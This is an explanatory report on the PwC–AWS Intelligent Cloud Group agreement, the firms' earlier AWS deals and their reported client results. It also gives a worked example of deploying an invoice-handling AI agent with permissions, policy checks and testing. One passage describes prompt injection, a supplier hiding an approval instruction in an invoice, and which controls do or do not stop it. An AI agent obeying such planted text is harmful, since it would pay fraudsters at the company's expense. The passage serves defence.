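# The PwC and AWS Intelligent Cloud Group: a deal to put AI agents to work inside companies

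## What did PwC and AWS announce?

On 30 November 2026, the professional services firm PwC and the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced a three-year agreement to set up a unit called the Intelligent Cloud Group. The group will help companies build AI agents into their operations and then run the resulting systems for them. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose the steps towards a goal and carry them out through other programs, with limited human direction. For example, while a chatbot might tell a customer how to file a complaint about a late delivery, an agent could look up the order, contact the carrier and issue a refund.

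Most of what outsiders know about the group comes from the two firms that are founding it.

### The two firms

PwC, short for PricewaterhouseCoopers, is one of the "Big Four" accounting networks, with Deloitte, EY and KPMG. It is a set of legally separate national firms that share a name and common standards. PwC says the network has more than 364,000 people in 136 countries, who work in audit, tax and legal services, deals and consulting. Its firms reported combined revenue of $56.9 billion for the year to June 2025. PwC is increasingly imposing common working practices on the firms and sharing resources between them, according to The Irish Times' *PwC UK boss Marco Amitrano wins bigger role in international shake-up* (2026).

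AWS is Amazon's cloud business. It owns data centres and rents out computing power, storage and software over the internet, so customers don't have to buy and maintain their own machines. Customers pay mostly based on how much they use. AWS also rents out AI models and the tools for building agents on them. Its sales were about $129 billion in 2025, more than twice PwC's revenue.

Many large companies hire consultancies to design and build the systems they run on a cloud provider's machines, and AWS has a formal partner programme for these consultancies. AWS lists PwC as a ten-year partner with more than 6,000 AWS certifications, which people earn by passing AWS exams.

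The contract between them is a "strategic collaboration agreement", AWS's name for a multi-year deal with a partner firm to develop and sell services together. AWS has signed such agreements with other companies. One is a unit of the advertising group WPP, which will help customers deploy AWS's AI agents, according to Telecompaper's *WPP, AWS team to help enterprises deploy agentic AI*. PwC signed a three-year agreement of this kind in 2023 and expanded the alliance to include generative AI in 2024. The dedicated group is new in November 2026.

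### One deal, two press releases

The announcement came on the opening day of re:Invent, AWS's annual conference in Las Vegas, a date confirmed in クラウド Watch's *AWSがAIエージェント基盤を6層で強化へ、OpenAI「GPT-6 Cyber」のBedrock提供も発表* (2026). Agents were the theme of the week, and AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, used the main keynote to present a strategy for them that put governance and security first (Kelly, *Trust and security top of mind*, 2026). The deal fit that theme because PwC, a large consultancy, was promising to install agents in big companies.

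Amazon posted two releases about the agreement that day. Both carry a New York dateline and describe a three-year strategic collaboration agreement, but they present it differently.

The first is a statement that PwC (2026) issued through the distribution service PR Newswire, under a headline in which PwC is "to establish" the group "with AWS". In the copy that Targeted News Service carried, PwC alone makes the announcement in the opening sentence, and the stated aim is to help companies turn their AI spending into "measurable business results".

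The other release is a joint statement from PwC and AWS. Its headline calls the agreement the "largest collaboration to date" between the two firms and doesn't mention the Intelligent Cloud Group. The opening, as Targeted News Service reproduced it, instead gives the aim as "large-scale business transformation" with agentic AI.

The two versions are compatible and almost certainly describe the same agreement, since the date, term and type of contract match, but they create different expectations. A client could hold PwC to the promise of "measurable business results" if someone specifies what will be measured. Readers can't check the claim of "largest", because no price is given and the word could refer to money, staff, countries or expected sales.

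### What the group will do

The group will help clients redesign their work around agents, update their software and data systems, and run the new systems over time (Dina, 2026, *PwC and AWS form a new group*).

Suppose that a bank wants agents to deal with disputed card payments. This is an invented case, but it shows why the three jobs come as a package:

- **Redesigning the work.** The bank has a workflow for disputes, meaning the sequence of steps, people and systems that takes a complaint from arrival to decision. Someone has to decide which steps an agent may take alone, which need a person's approval, and what happens to the unclear cases. An agent dropped into the old sequence may only produce drafts faster for the same queue of human checkers.
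- **Updating software and data.** An agent can look up a payment only if the bank's payment system lets other programs query it. Older systems often do not, and customer records may sit in several databases that disagree with one another. Much of this job is ordinary computer modernisation, of a sort that consultancies sold long before agents existed.
- **Running the result.** Card rules change, suppliers replace their AI models, and an agent that handled last year's disputes well may mishandle new ones. Somebody has to watch for errors, control costs and step in when the system fails.

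The last of these is a managed service, which means that PwC runs a system or a business process for a client over time, for a continuing fee. PwC already sells such services. *PwC Australia moves beyond advising with AI cybersecurity offering* (Umesh, 2026) describes one for cyber security that PwC's Australian firm launched in October 2026. Clients pay a subscription, and PwC watches their systems for threats around the clock and responds to attacks. A client of the Intelligent Cloud Group could likewise keep paying PwC long after the consultants have finished their redesign.

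The group opens in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Australia and India, and PwC plans to extend it across its network later. Its first target industries are pharmaceuticals and life sciences; healthcare; banking and capital markets; and energy, utilities and resources, according to *PwC partners with AWS to turn enterprise AI into commercial results* (Umesh, 2026). Mistakes in these fields can be expensive or dangerous, and regulators watch most of them closely, so clients have a reason to want an established firm's help and the agents have to meet a higher standard.

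PwC is a customer under the deal as well as a seller. Dina reports that PwC will use AWS's agent tools in its own advisory, tax and managed services businesses, and AWS's development tools to write software for clients faster. PwC also says it is enlarging its team of AI-focused engineers. The businesses listed do not include audit, in which PwC checks other companies' accounts.

Executives from both companies presented the deal as more about business than technology. Tyson Cornell, who leads PwC's advisory business worldwide and in the United States, said that clients "aren't approaching AI as a technology upgrade" and want it to work across the whole company. Ruba Borno, the AWS vice-president responsible for partners, similarly told Umesh's readers that the value lies in rethinking how a business operates and that automating a single task is not enough. Both companies sell services based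 on that premise, and a client that could get most of the benefit by giving its staff a good AI tool would have less need of a group like this one.

### The one named client

Dina names one early client, the American railway company Norfolk Southern. PwC can therefore cite a large customer, but Dina does not describe the work, so it is unclear whether the railway regularly uses agents, what they do there, or whether they have saved any money.

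Freight rail is not on the group's list of first industries, so Norfolk Southern is a weak guide to what a hospital or a bank should expect. The phrase "early client" is also imprecise. PwC is only now establishing the group, so the work either began under PwC's existing business or has barely begun.

Second, Norfolk Southern already had its own AI programme well before the announcement. Lewis (2025), in *How Norfolk Southern is Using AI to Help 'Move the US Economy'*, profiled the executive in charge of it, Mabby Amouie, whose responsibilities ranged from sensor data to machine-learning models for safety and efficiency across a 28,000-mile network. Anyone assessing later results at the railway will have to separate what PwC and AWS added from what the company was already doing. A proposed merger with the rival railway Union Pacific complicates this further. Norfolk Southern (2026) was still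 gathering customers' support for the merger in September, and if it goes ahead, the merged company may want to rethink its computer systems anyway.

### Why government work is missing in two countries

The group will also serve the public sector, but Umesh reports that it will do so only outside the United States and Australia. Both are among the five launch countries, and the exception excludes the US public sector, a very large buyer of technology services.

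PwC's past sales of government consulting businesses may explain this. In 2018 PwC sold its US public sector consulting business to the private equity firm Veritas Capital, and the business became Guidehouse. In 2023 PwC's Australian firm sold its government practice to the investor Allegro Funds for one Australian dollar, and the practice became Scyne Advisory. That sale followed a scandal in which a PwC partner shared confidential government tax plans with colleagues, who used them to win clients.

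The exception thus covers exactly the countries where PwC gave up this line of work. Neither firm gives this as the reason, but coincidence seems unlikely. It is less clear what keeps PwC out today. Sellers of a business commonly promise not to compete with it for some years. Such a promise could still bind PwC in Australia, but one made in the United States in 2018 would probably have expired by now. PwC may be staying out in the United States because it sold the staff and contracts it would need and has not rebuilt them.

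### Company, joint venture or PwC practice?

Accounts of the group's status differ. Umesh writes that the two firms "will establish a dedicated global unit" and later calls it a "venture", which sounds like a jointly owned business. In PwC's own headline, PwC establishes the group with AWS as a collaborator.

Another PwC deal from 2026 helps to settle whether the AWS agreement created a joint venture. In September, PwC's US and Indian firms agreed to combine advisory operations, and PwC (2026) called the result a "joint venture" in the headline of its release. That deal had the features one would expect of a new jointly owned business. PwC India was contributing its consulting business and the US firm its advisory capabilities in India, and they expected to close the transaction in the first half of 2027, according to Business Standard's *PwC US, PwC India form JV to combine advisory talent,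 capabilities* (2026). The reports of the AWS agreement mention no shares, no transfer of a business and no closing date.

The Intelligent Cloud Group is probably a practice within PwC, supported by a contract with AWS, rather than a joint venture. A client would then normally sign with a national PwC firm and pay AWS for the computing, directly or through PwC. If an agent made a costly mistake, the client would have to work out from its contracts which supplier was responsible. In a joint venture, PwC and AWS would share ownership and profits, and the client might sign with the new company.

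Even on this reading, the group's place inside PwC is unclear. PwC already has a business called Cloud, Engineering, Data, and AI, with a global leadership team. PwC's website lists the head of that business as an executive sponsor of the firm's alliances with cloud and AI companies. The new group could be part of this business, a separate group alongside it, or largely a new name for people who already work there. Because PwC is a network of separate firms, the global group has to draw its staff from firms in at least five countries.

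### What the firms have not disclosed

The clearest omission is the deal's value, which Dina notes neither firm gave. PwC has published figures for similar agreements. *PwC US Expands Google Cloud Alliance With $400m Investment* (Roy, 2026) reported that PwC's US firm announced a three-year, $400 million investment in its alliance with Google Cloud in January 2026. PwC (2023) forecast that its earlier agreement with AWS would deliver about $800 million in value to clients. Either an investment figure or a forecast of client benefits for the new deal would have given some meaning to the word "largest".

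Dina's account also doesn't include the group's headcount or its leader's name. Cornell and Borno spoke for the agreement, but both run much larger operations. The account also contains no targets, such as a number of clients, an amount of revenue or a count of agents in regular use by a given date. The lack of targets is the most awkward gap because PwC presents the deal as a way to get measurable results from AI. In three years, the two firms will be free to choose which measure they use to call the deal a success.

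## What came of PwC's earlier agreements with AWS?

PwC announced two agreements with AWS before the one in November 2026. The first came with an $800 million goal, and neither firm appears to have said whether they reached it. The partnership has since produced software that clients can buy and client success stories, although nearly all the figures in those stories come from PwC, AWS or the clients.

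### The $800 million goal of 2023

On 7 September 2023 PwC announced a three-year worldwide agreement with AWS, meant to deliver US$800 million "of value to clients". The services ranged from moving clients' systems into AWS's data centres to cyber security and climate reporting, and the two firms aimed to involve staff in 16 countries.

PwC did not define "value" in the announcement. The $800 million could be what clients would save or earn as a result of the work, or what they would pay for it, since consultancies often call the price of a contract its value.

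The goal was modest on either reading. PwC said the collaboration had already helped more than 200 of its clients in the Fortune 500, a ranking of the largest American companies by revenue. Split equally among 200 clients, $800 million is $4 million each over three years, a small amount for companies that take in billions of dollars a year. If the figure meant sales, it would be about $267 million a year, less than half a per cent of the PwC network's latest annual revenue.

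PwC cited more than 200 "projects" at the top of the release and more than 200 "clients" lower down. The two counts aren't interchangeable, because one client can have several projects. Both describe work that existed on the day of the announcement, so they can't be results of the three years that followed.

Those three years ended in September 2026. PwC did not mention the goal when it announced its next agreement with AWS in 2024, and does not mention it on its current web page about the alliance. In December 2025, PwC's head of alliances, Patrick Pugh, talked about the partnership in Channel Insider's *PwC Alliances Head on AWS Partnership, Enterprise AI & More* (2025), but the article contains no figures for what clients had gained. Pugh recommended that clients first decide which outcomes they want and how to measure them, but also said of return on investment that "how we understand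 that has changed".

The firms may have missed the goal and not said so, but it is at least as likely that nobody could calculate the total. That would require a before-and-after comparison for every project, on terms each client accepted.

By April 2024, PwC was describing the deal on its website as a "multi-million dollar" agreement that came with "investment from AWS". AWS therefore seems to have put money into the partnership, but PwC didn't say how much or what the money was for.

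### Generative AI for regulated industries, 2024

The second agreement came on 3 December 2024, at that year's re:Invent. PwC (2024) did not give the agreement's value or length, and it is unclear whether the agreement replaced the 2023 contract or added to it.

PwC and AWS promised generative AI applications for particular industries, including heavily regulated ones such as pharmaceuticals, financial services and energy. They would build these on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for using AI models from several makers and building agents on them. PwC would also add AWS's new automated reasoning checks to products it already sold. These checks use formal logic to test an AI model's answer against written rules.

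Two clients appeared in the announcement, the oil producer Continental Resources and the health insurer WellSense, but neither reported any results. Continental's chief information officer said the company had picked PwC at the beginning of 2024 to help with its generative AI strategy, so that work began well before the agreement.

Products followed the agreements. AWS made the automated reasoning checks generally available on 6 August 2025, according to brainai-pro's *PwC and AWS Build Responsible AI with Automated Reasoning on Amazon Bedrock* (2025), a summary of an AWS blog post. One use of the checks in that summary is PwC's Regulated Content Orchestrator, which drafts promotional claims for medicines.

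PwC now lists ten products on AWS. At least four are for drug makers, and another makes projections for Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of America's public health insurance for older people. None is specifically for energy companies, although PwC's technology chief, Matt Wood, names utilities among the sectors where the firm applies the checks. So PwC has most clearly kept its promise in pharmaceuticals. The list doesn't show how many clients use any of the products.

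### Two product launches in 2025

In 2025 PwC put more of its own agent software on AWS, starting on 15 July with agent OS, which connects and supervises agents from different suppliers. *PwC expands agent OS to AWS* (Hayes, Supplee and Hood, 2025) explained that clients could now run agent OS inside their own AWS systems. They could connect it to the AI models on Bedrock and to AWS's tools for reading scanned documents, storing files and searching data. A company that already kept its data on AWS would not have to rebuild anything for another cloud. The three PwC executives gave no price or number of users.

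On 11 September 2025, PwC's Australian firm began selling seven agent-based services on AWS Marketplace, an online shop where AWS customers buy software and services from other companies. Four concern data and the systems that hold it. Their agents correct faulty records, design data structures, write code for data platforms and search system logs for risks. The other three cover operational resilience, customer experience and cyber security controls.

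Ro Antao, who leads the firm's advisory business, said the launch would make agents available to companies that "previously couldn't access this level of technology" (PwC Australia, 2025). This is hard to judge because PwC sets a custom price for each buyer, according to *PwC Australia offers agentic AI solutions through AWS marketplace* (2025), so a small company can't tell from the listing whether it can afford the service. The benefit is clearer for companies that already buy from AWS, because they can use a purchasing process they know.

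### What clients gained

Both firms publish results for individual clients. The main examples come from PwC's *Faster forecasts to fuel a data-driven future* (2025), about the electric car maker Lucid; PwC's *Insurance customer service enhancements with Amazon cloud* (2024); a blog post by Williams, Chittor Sundaram and Munsadwala (2026), *Deploying agentic AI at enterprise scale with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*; and shorter items on the firms' websites.

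| Client | Work | Reported result | Who gave the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyndham, hotels (2023) | Rebuilding the data systems of its loyalty scheme | Missed stays down 50%; billing closed in hours | A Wyndham executive, quoted by PwC |
| Wyndham (later project) | Agents that review changes to hotel brand standards | Review time down 94%; 40–80 hours saved per review | PwC |
| Lucid, electric cars (2025) | Forecasting and other finance tasks | Forecasts in under a minute instead of weeks | Lucid's finance executives and PwC |
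| Unnamed US insurer (2024) | Automated customer service | 70% of calls diverted from call centres; staff able to handle 60% more calls | PwC |
| Unnamed global company (2026) | Agents for analysts who track cloud spending | Database queries in minutes instead of 8 hours or more | Williams and colleagues, of PwC |
| Unnamed client in pharmaceuticals | AI for quality control | Complaints handled in 1 day instead of 15–20; work of about 100 full-time staff saved | AWS |

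No outside party measured any of these results. Most of them are about speed, and a faster process does not always save an equal amount of work. At the global company, for example, analysts used to send their questions to an engineering team and wait for someone to write the database query. Now an agent drafts the query, and the analyst checks and runs it. Williams and colleagues report that this cut "time-to-insight" by over 99%. Much of the time saved must have been spent waiting in the queue, since an engineer doesn't normally need eight hours to write a routine query.

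The pharmaceutical figures are hard to reconcile. Going from 15–20 days to one day is a cut of more than 90%, yet AWS also reports an 80% reduction in complaint processing time for the same system. The two figures may cover different steps. AWS also projects a cost saving of about 40%.

Lucid is the most useful case because it has a second, more candid account. PwC wrote in November 2025 that 14 uses of AI were "scaling across the business" after ten weeks. ZenML's *Scaling Finance Operations with Agentic AI in a High-Growth EV Manufacturer* (2025) summarises a conference panel on the same project by staff from Lucid and PwC. ZenML, which sells software for running AI systems, describes the 14 as proofs of concept, meaning early versions that test whether an idea can work. Lucid had deployed agent OS, the layer that coordinates the agents, only a week before the conference. The team regarded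 80% accuracy as a good starting point.

The panel also described a mistake by Lucid's forecasting model. Buyers rushed to order electric cars before American tax credits ended on 30 September 2025. The model treated the rush as something that happens every year, and people had to correct it. Planning production around the uncorrected forecast could have been expensive. PwC's page on Lucid gives the speed of the forecasts but not their accuracy.

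Bank of Montreal gave a similarly mixed picture at re:Invent in 2025, after what PwC called a two-year journey with the bank. Ram Peddu, the bank's chief data and analytics officer for risk and finance, said that pilots are easy to build and that the biggest challenge is getting them into regular use in real work. His team had built a trial version of a policy management tool in eight hours instead of the usual three months. The automatic transcript that Kazuya published in *AWS re:Invent 2025-PwC & BMO* contains no measured financial return. Peddu said the previous year had been about experimenting and the current one would be about return on investment.

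Wyndham was presumably satisfied with PwC's work rebuilding its data systems on AWS, because the hotel company later hired PwC again for AI agents. That decision may be better evidence of success than any of the percentages. AWS can take only part of the credit for the agents. The project began with a platform for hotel owners that runs on Salesforce software, according to PwC's *AI drove 94% faster brand updates and cut call time in half*.

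### How much the partnership has grown

PwC had more than 5,200 AWS-certified professionals, according to the 2023 announcement. AWS now lists more than 6,000 certifications at PwC, but one person can hold several, so the number of certified people may not have risen. The number of "AWS Ambassadors" at PwC, experts whom AWS recognises at its partner firms, has gone from 15 to 16.

AWS also lists 20 "competencies" for PwC, which are specialist badges it awards to partners. By February 2026, PwC had added one for generative AI. Deloitte is well ahead in both competencies and certifications. In *Agentic AI Accelerators*, Deloitte claims 30 competencies and more than 17,500 certifications, along with over 230 AI agents on AWS Marketplace. PwC is an established AWS partner, but a client that mainly wants certified staff could choose Deloitte, a larger firm.

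### What is new in 2026

The dedicated group is the clearest change. PwC spread the earlier work across its existing practices without creating a named unit, whereas the Intelligent Cloud Group should eventually have a leader and a budget that clients and partners can identify.

Under the new terms, PwC will also use AWS's AI tools itself. In 2023 and 2024 it promised to build things for clients with AWS's technology, but neither announcement committed it to using AWS's AI tools in its own advisory or tax work. PwC will now face some of the same problems as its clients, and it will have its own costs and error rates, which it can choose to report.

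PwC already listed managed services (running systems for clients) among half a dozen other offerings in 2023. In the new deal, this is one of the group's main jobs, and the systems now include AI agents.

Much of the rest of the deal resembles the earlier agreements. The three-year term matches the 2023 agreement, and all five launch countries were among the 16 in that plan. Pharmaceuticals, finance and energy were the regulated industries PwC singled out in 2024. But neither later agreement has an equivalent of the $800 million goal.

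Clients can expect the group to deliver working software and to make some narrow, well-chosen tasks much faster. They have less reason to expect agents to run whole operations soon, because much of the work at Lucid was still experimental when PwC presented it as a success. Outsiders will probably see more case studies about time saved, but no total for all clients. PwC could improve on this by recording costs and error rates at Norfolk Southern before the group's agents change anything there, and publishing the same figures a year later.

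## How does an AI agent get into a company's daily work?

Choosing the AI model is a small part of bringing an agent into a company's daily work. Before regular use, the company also has to settle its own rules, repair its data, connect its software, set limits for the agent and test it. Someone then has to monitor the agent for as long as it runs.

Suppose a manufacturer buys parts from hundreds of suppliers and wants an agent to handle invoices that do not match their orders. This example and its figures are made up and do not describe a known Intelligent Cloud Group project.

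### Deciding what the agent may do

Before paying a supplier, an accounts department normally compares the order, the warehouse's record of what arrived, and the invoice. If they match, software can approve the payment without AI.

The work starts when the invoice doesn't match the order. Say the manufacturer ordered 500 valves at $10.00 each and the supplier billed $10.40, so the invoice is for $5,200 instead of $5,000. The supplier may have made a mistake, or a buyer may have agreed to the new price by email and forgotten to update the order. Today a clerk looks up the order, searches for the email, asks the buyer and writes to the supplier.

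Consultants would begin by recording what the clerks actually do, including the shortcuts that the official procedure leaves out. The manufacturer can then divide the work, perhaps like this:

| Problem | The agent's part | A person's part |
|---|---|---|
| Price up to 2% above the order, invoice under $2,000 | Approves the invoice and records why | Checks a random sample |
| Price more than 2% above the order | Finds the contract and emails, and writes a recommendation | A manager approves or refuses |
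| Supplier billed for more than arrived | Asks the warehouse to recount and drafts a query | Sends the query |
| Supplier's bank details have changed | Stops work on the invoice | Phones the supplier on a number already on file |

The manufacturer should have a person handle bank details because fraudsters often pose as suppliers and ask for payment into a new account. A phone call to check the request takes a few minutes, and a mistake could cost the manufacturer the whole payment.

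Mapping the work can also show that some of it is unnecessary. Pip Gilbert, AWS's head of partners in Australia and New Zealand, suggested that an agent might cut a five-step workflow to two (Page, 2026, *AWS shifts AI cost conversation from tokens to tasks*). Sometimes the best change needs no agent. If outdated price lists cause most of the mismatches, the manufacturer should update them.

### Connecting the data and the old software

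Many invoices arrive as scans or PDFs. Amazon Textract, one of the AWS tools that Hayes and colleagues connected to PwC's agent OS, extracts forms and tables from these files. PwC also sells its own product, AI-Driven Annotation, which uses language models on Bedrock to extract data from documents.

An agent can read an invoice correctly and still mishandle it unless someone has written down what an experienced clerk knows about the company's records. The same supplier may appear in the accounts under three names. The warehouse may count valves in boxes of ten while the supplier counts single valves, so a delivery of 50 and an invoice for 500 describe the same shipment.

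AWS introduced AWS Context, a service for this problem, at re:Invent in December 2026. Companies use it to build "context graphs", which map their data and the information needed to interpret it (Kelly, 2026, *Business context is a “fundamental” requirement for effective AI agents*). The manufacturer could record in its graph that a box holds ten valves, but its staff would still have to discover such facts and correct them when the packaging changes.

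The agent also has to reach the systems that hold the orders and delivery records. Here the main standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to call other programs. It works roughly as follows:

1. The orders system offers a "tool", with a name, a short description and a list of the inputs it needs. One tool might be "look up order", which needs an order number.
2. The software that runs the agent gives the AI model a list of the available tools.
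3. When the model needs an order, it writes a request that contains the tool's name and the order number.
4. The software passes on the request and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step.

MCP lets the manufacturer connect its orders system once and have several agents use it. Without a common standard like this, engineers would have to write a separate connection for each combination of agent and program.

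Most older programs do not offer MCP tools. AWS sells a service called Gateway that converts a program's existing interfaces into such tools. Gateway is part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's main set of services for building and running agents. AWS's *Overview* describes each service.

If an old system has no interface that other programs can use, AgentCore also has a browser tool that lets an agent open web pages and fill in forms. AWS describes this option in *Amazon Bedrock Agentcore* for companies that run their accounts on SAP, a widely used business software. The tool is better as a fallback, because a change to a page's layout can cause the agent to make errors. A proper software interface costs more at the start but is easier to test.

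### Choosing a model and building the agent

On Bedrock, the manufacturer could choose Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-6 or Amazon Ergo, which AWS launched in December 2026 for long tasks with many steps. Ergo's weights are open, so companies can download it and run it on their own machines (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up*).

Using the strongest model for every step would waste money, because some steps, such as finding an invoice number, are easy. Working out from a long email exchange whether a buyer agreed to a higher price is harder. Bedrock's new "smart routing" chooses a model for each request and can cut costs by up to 50% compared with always using the strongest one, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Expands Bedrock With Access Controls* (2026). The saving depends on how many requests are easy. If the router sends a difficult dispute to a weak model, one wrong payment could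 cancel the savings from thousands of easy requests, so the manufacturer should test the agent with routing switched on.

Developers can build the agent with an AgentCore service called Harness. They specify a model, standing instructions and a list of tools. Harness then runs a loop until the job is done. In each round, the model chooses a step, the software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. Each session runs in its own isolated virtual machine, which helps keep one supplier's case separate from another's.

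Two other services are useful for invoices. Memory stores information between sessions, such as a supplier's practice of always billing separately for freight. It needs some supervision, since an agent that stores incorrect information about a supplier can repeat the mistake on every later invoice from that supplier. Code Interpreter lets the agent run a short program to calculate a price difference, which is more reliable than having a language model estimate it.

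Customers can also use Anthropic's version of the agent loop on AWS, through Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock. The service has been in preview since 2 December 2026, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026). The same day, AWS began offering Claude inside customers' own data centres, for organisations that must keep certain data on their premises. Amazon promises that neither AWS nor the model makers will use customers' content to train models. This matters even to a manufacturer, because its invoices show what it pays each supplier.

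PwC's agent OS becomes useful when there are several agents. The manufacturer's purchasing department might already use an agent from another software company. With agent OS, staff can describe in ordinary language when one agent should hand work to another, according to *PwC Updates AI Agent Orchestrator With Support for AWS-Native Services* (Smith, 2025). They might write that a dispute goes to the purchasing agent if the supplier has not replied within five days. They can also reuse one workflow as part of a larger one.

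A company with a single agent on AWS may not need agent OS. AgentCore already includes connections, monitoring and a registry of approved agents and tools, and it works with models from outside AWS.

These products are at different stages of development. In *AWS Finally Brings the AI Fight*, Hinchcliffe (2026) warned technology managers to distinguish services available now from invitation-only previews and promises for 2027. A sensible client would build its first agent on the established parts of AgentCore and treat features such as smart routing as a possible way to save money later.

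### Setting permissions and limits

An agent with permission to approve invoices could approve the wrong ones. Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at AWS, said at re:Invent, "An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions." Albertson (2026) also reported in *Agents at the center* that AWS's Matt Garman warned that companies will use agents only for small tasks if they cannot trust them.

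The simplest way to limit an agent is to withhold tools it doesn't need. The manufacturer's agent needs to read orders, delivery records and contracts, draft emails and approve small invoices. It doesn't need to change a supplier's bank details, so it shouldn't have a tool for doing so.

AgentCore's Identity service controls which systems the agent can log in to. It also lets an agent act on behalf of an employee who has signed in, according to AWS's *release notes*. The manufacturer can use this to keep a junior clerk's agent from having wider access than the clerk has.

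Another AgentCore service, Policy, checks every request to use a tool before the tool runs. Staff can write the rules in ordinary language, and the service converts them into a formal policy language, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025). In the example, the rule would let the agent approve an invoice only if it is under $2,000 and no more than 2% above the order. If the agent tried to approve the $5,200 valve invoice, Policy would block the request, whatever reasons the agent gave.

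This is safer than putting the same rule in the agent's instructions, because a model can misread an instruction or fail to follow it. A dishonest supplier could also hide a sentence in an invoice telling the agent to approve it, which is known as prompt injection. Policy would still stop a payment above the limit, but not a false $900 invoice that met all the conditions, so the manufacturer also needs to keep the limits low and check a sample of small payments.

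Greenlight, a service that AWS launched at re:Invent in 2026, likewise turns a company's plain-language rules into limits that its agents have to follow.

### Testing an answer against written rules

The automated reasoning checks that PwC adopted in 2024 test what a model writes, such as an agent's recommendation to a manager, whereas Policy controls what the agent does.

The company first uploads a document containing its rules. Bedrock splits the text into small units, uses language models to translate them into formal logic, and combines the results into a set of rules and variables. It also produces a report that links each rule to the sentences it came from, so that an accounts manager with no training in logic can look for mistakes. The company tests the rules before using them.

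For example, the manufacturer's handbook might contain this sentence: "A manager must approve any invoice priced more than 2% above the order." It becomes a rule with two variables:

*If overcharge percentage > 2, then needs approval = true.*

Now suppose the agent writes about the valves: "The price is 4% above the order. This invoice doesn't need a manager's approval." The check has two steps, which AWS sets out in *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*:

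1. **Translate.** Language models turn the answer into values for the variables: overcharge percentage = 4, and needs approval = false.
2. **Validate.** A solver, which is a program that works out whether logical statements can all be true together, compares these values with the rule. Since 4 is more than 2, the rule requires approval. The answer contradicts it, and the result is "invalid".

The result also shows which rule the answer broke. The manufacturer's software can send this information back to the agent and request a corrected recommendation.

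If the agent instead writes that the price is 1% above the order and that no approval is necessary, the solver cannot confirm it, though most readers of the handbook would agree. The rule covers only overcharges above 2%, so a smaller one might still need approval for some other reason. The result is "satisfiable", meaning that the answer could be true or false under the rules. To get a "valid" result, the manufacturer has to add the unstated rule that no approval is necessary at 2% or below.

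A customer's results therefore depend on how well it has defined its policy. AWS acknowledged this when it added tools for improving policies (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). Writing the rules out in full can be useful in itself, because two managers may discover that they have been applying the same rule differently.

### What the checks cannot catch

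Automated Reasoning checks show that an answer, once translated, agrees with the written rules, but the facts in the answer can still be wrong. This is narrower than the "verifiable proof" of a response's accuracy that AWS promised when it first previewed the checks in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024).

Suppose the agent misreads the price of a valve as $10.04 instead of $10.40. It reports an overcharge of 0.4% and recommends payment without approval. The answer passes the completed rule because the reasoning is correct and only the price is false. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives a similar example, in which a student's claim to an extension based on a fake doctor's note may pass if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine.

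The translation can also go wrong, because language models do it. AWS has several models translate each answer and measures how many of the translations match. Customers can require more of them to match, but then they get more results marked "ambiguous". Matching translations can still be wrong, since several models can mistranslate an unclear sentence in the same way.

Three further limits matter for invoices:

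- The checks do not detect prompt injection, so the manufacturer needs separate filters for hidden instructions.
- They report a problem but do not block the answer. The manufacturer's own software has to act on the result.
- They support only US English. Germany is one of the group's launch countries, and a German client would have to translate its rules and its agents' answers first, which adds another chance of error.

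Some decisions do not suit formal rules. For example, a manager may accept a late price rise from a supplier that helped the company through a shortage. AWS says automated reasoning is not suited to subjective decisions that need human judgement. The checks are most useful where a company already has precise rules and makes the same kind of decision many times.

### Testing the agent on past invoices

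The manufacturer can test the agent on last year's mismatched invoices, because it has a record of how the clerks settled them. It can switch off the agent's power to approve anything and compare the agent's decisions with the clerks'. An experienced clerk should look at every disagreement, because last year's decision may have been wrong.

The test needs to include unusual cases, such as duplicate invoices, foreign currencies and attempted fraud. The developers should also set some invoices aside and never use them while improving the agent. Otherwise the agent may do well on familiar cases but poorly on new ones.

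AgentCore's Evaluations service can score how well an agent carries out tasks and handles unusual inputs, both before and after launch. For invoices, the manufacturer should also record whether the agent found the right order, calculated the right amount and made the right decision, because an agent can give a clear, polite explanation about the wrong order.

A small test can fail to reveal how often an agent makes serious mistakes. If an agent makes none on 200 invoices, its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, by a statistical rule of thumb (divide three by the number of cases). At that rate, it would make about 150 serious mistakes in 10,000 invoices. If it made none on 1,000 test invoices, that upper estimate would fall to about 30.

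### How small errors add up

An agent can be very reliable at each step and still get many invoices wrong. Suppose it handles each invoice in ten steps: it reads the invoice, identifies the supplier, finds the order, finds the delivery record, matches the items, calculates the difference, looks up the contract, makes a decision, drafts a message and updates the accounts. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, and mistakes at different steps are independent, it will make at least one mistake on about 18% of invoices.

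The chance that all ten steps succeed is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%. About 1,829 of every 10,000 invoices would contain at least one error.

If the manufacturer's checks catch 90% of the faulty invoices before payment, they would stop about 1,646 and miss about 183. People would need about 137 hours to review the caught invoices, at five minutes each.

That could still be a good bargain. At ten minutes each, the 10,000 invoices would have taken clerks almost 1,700 hours. But the value of the time saved has to cover the cost of the system and the 183 unnoticed errors. If each error cost $200, like the overcharge on the valves, the total would be $36,600. One large payment to a fraudster could cost more than that. Clerks make mistakes too, so the manufacturer should measure their error rate before it judges the agent's.

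The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Invoices with an error | Errors missed by the checks | Time to review those caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% per step, independent errors, checks catch 90% | 1,829 | 183 | 137 hours |
| The agent corrects half of its own mistakes | 956 | 96 | 72 hours |
| All errors fall on the same invoices | 200 | 20 | 15 hours |
| The checks catch only 50% | 1,829 | 915 | 76 hours |

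Self-correction can make each step more reliable. An agent that finds no order under a certain number might detect that it misread a digit and try again. If it fixes half of its mistakes this way, each step becomes 99% reliable and the number of faulty invoices falls by almost half. But to get 99% of invoices completely right, the agent would need about 99.9% reliability at each step. It also has to leave correct answers alone, since a second attempt can introduce an error.

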